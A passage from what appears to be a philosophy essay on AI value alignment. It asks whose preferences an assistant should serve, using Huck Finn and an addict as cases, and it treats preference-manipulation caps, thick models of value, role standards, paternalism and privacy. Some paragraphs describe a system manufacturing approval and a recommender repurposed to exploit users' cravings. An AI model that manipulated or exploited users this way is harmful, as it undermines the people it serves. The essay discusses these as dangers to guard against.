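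A second limit is meant to stop the system from manufacturing approval. It caps the total difference over time between the person's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline, such as the system leaving her alone. Suppose the addict's desire for the drug would stay at 0.8 if nobody intervened, and an assistant reduces it by 0.06 a week until it reaches 0.2 in week ten. The weekly differences grow from 0.06 to 0.6 and add up to 3.3. A system that raised another man's desire from 0.2 to 0.8 at the same speed would also score 3.3. Any cap would therefore permit both changes or neither, so the other limits would have to distinguish the cure from the addiction.

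Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They also require the system not to make people's factual errors worse, but they exclude moral disagreement, so this requirement largely doesn't cover Huck's belief that Jim belongs to someone. They also limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, but this limit would be met equally well if Huck stopped caring about Jim or if he stopped feeling guilty.

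### Reasons and social norms

Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value," which record why something matters to a person and what it relates to. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about a difficult decision and asks what they pay attention to when choosing. The method counts something as a value only if the person uses it to choose and doesn't want it merely as a means to something else. For example, people asked how a chatbot should talk to a Christian girl considering an abortion might say they pay attention to whether the reply is kind or supportive, whereas asking which outcome they preferred would mostly divide them.

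Such an interview might work better with Huck than asking for his verdict. He would call helping Jim wicked, but if asked what he was attending to when he tore up the letter, he would talk about Jim's kindness on the raft. The interviewer could then record gratitude and loyalty among Huck's values. But Huck might also say that he had never been harmed by Jim's owner, and the interviewer would have to record that too.

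The addict might say that he attends to relief. The method would leave this out if he wants relief only to get through the day, but might count it if he describes the drug as part of what makes his life good. Watson remarks that some people think tobacco completes a fine meal, which suggests that someone who gives the second answer isn't necessarily confused.

Edelman and colleagues suggest choosing between values by asking whether one corrects an error or omission in another. A respect for property that leaves out Jim's claim to his own life has an obvious omission. They think models of this kind could represent the rejection of slavery as a change supported by more general moral principles, whereas a list of preferences shows only that people's preferences changed. But someone has to recognise the omission, and Huck doesn't. If the system recognises it for him, it is no longer following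 his values as they stand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role instead of aiming at any individual's preferences. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should help agree on what that involves. A good assistant wouldn't help a user return someone to slavery, so the designer wouldn't have to decide which of Huck's motives was really his.

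Whether the standard works depends on who gets to agree to it. In Huck's town, the accepted view was that a decent person reported runaways. Edelman and colleagues mention one account on which a community's acceptance makes something a norm, and another on which the right principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. The first account would require sending Jim back, while the second would let him reject the rule that enslaves him. A company that settled the standard by asking only the people who already had a say would risk repeating the town's mistake.

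Role standards also offer limited help with private matters. A pharmacist's standards may forbid supplying an addict whether he hates his addiction or welcomes it, but no social norm determines whether a tired woman should read or watch videos. A good assistant would presumably do what she wanted, but it would still have to find out what that was. Standards seem best suited to protecting other people from a user's motives. Within those limits, a designer still needs a way to decide which of the user's own motives to serve.

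### Exploitation, paternalism and privacy

A system that can detect when the woman's craving is strongest could also be used to exploit her when she is most vulnerable. Very little would have to change. If a company replaced enrichment with profit as the goal of Anwar and colleagues' recommender, it could use the same estimates of temptation to choose the most profitable ways to tempt people.

A system can exploit cravings without representing them. The imaginary pantry did this with its owner's weakness for Doritos, and Edelman and colleagues describe companies that have learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. Leaving cravings out of the model therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, but an explicit estimate is easier to sell and to reuse for a new product than a pattern implicit in a ranking algorithm. Keeping the estimate on the user's own device, where advertisers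 can't read it, would be safer. Auditors could also test the system by raising only the estimated craving. If the system then offers items that are more expensive or harder to stop eating, it is using the craving against the user.

The opposite danger is paternalism, because a company that can dismiss choices as biased can dismiss the ones it dislikes. Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to ratings suspected of bias. With the threshold at 0.5 and a fairly sharp cut-off (k = 10), a rating with a 10% estimated chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. If the company's bias detector happened to assign a high chance of bias to complaints about price or refusals, those complaints would have almost no effect on training, and this would be recorded as correcting for bias.

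One reply is that no option is neutral, since every ranking and default already favours some motives over others. That justifies making a choice, but not hiding it. A company could require the user's own statement before it discounts anything, apply the same test to praise as to complaints, and publish what the system would have learned without the correction. The user should also be able to turn the correction off.

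An addict may use an off switch at the worst moment. A delay would help, with the system complying if he still wants the correction off the next day. Permanent locks are harder to justify, as Huck's case shows. If he had asked a system devoted to his endorsed preferences to make sure he sent the letter on the day he wrote it, the system would have sent it before he could tear it up. Letting people change their minds will sometimes mean letting the addict relapse, but it also protects people whose considered views are wrong and anyone those views would harm.

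The privacy objection applies even if nobody exploits or overrules the user. People have a reasonable interest in keeping some motives to themselves, and the donor who conceals his wish for admiration would mind if his assistant wrote it down. Someone else might see the record, or work out the motive from what the assistant does, for example if it only suggests public gifts. A wrong guess can do as much damage. If a man's family sees that his assistant has classed him as attracted to men, or a manager's employer sees that his assistant has classed him as prejudiced, he will find the label hard to disprove.

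An assistant can often do its job without naming a person's hidden motive, though designers can say that people's records reveal such motives anyway and that a good assistant has to understand the person it works for. It can ask the donor whether he wants his name on the gift, and it can block videos at nine because the woman asked it to, without working out why she watches them. Where a hidden motive harms other people, as in hiring, a company can change the procedure for everyone without diagnosing individuals. When people mention an unwanted motive themselves, they have already given up some of their privacy in exchange for help. Designers should need a strong reason to look for motives that a user hasn't mentioned, and curiosity about what he is really like isn't one.
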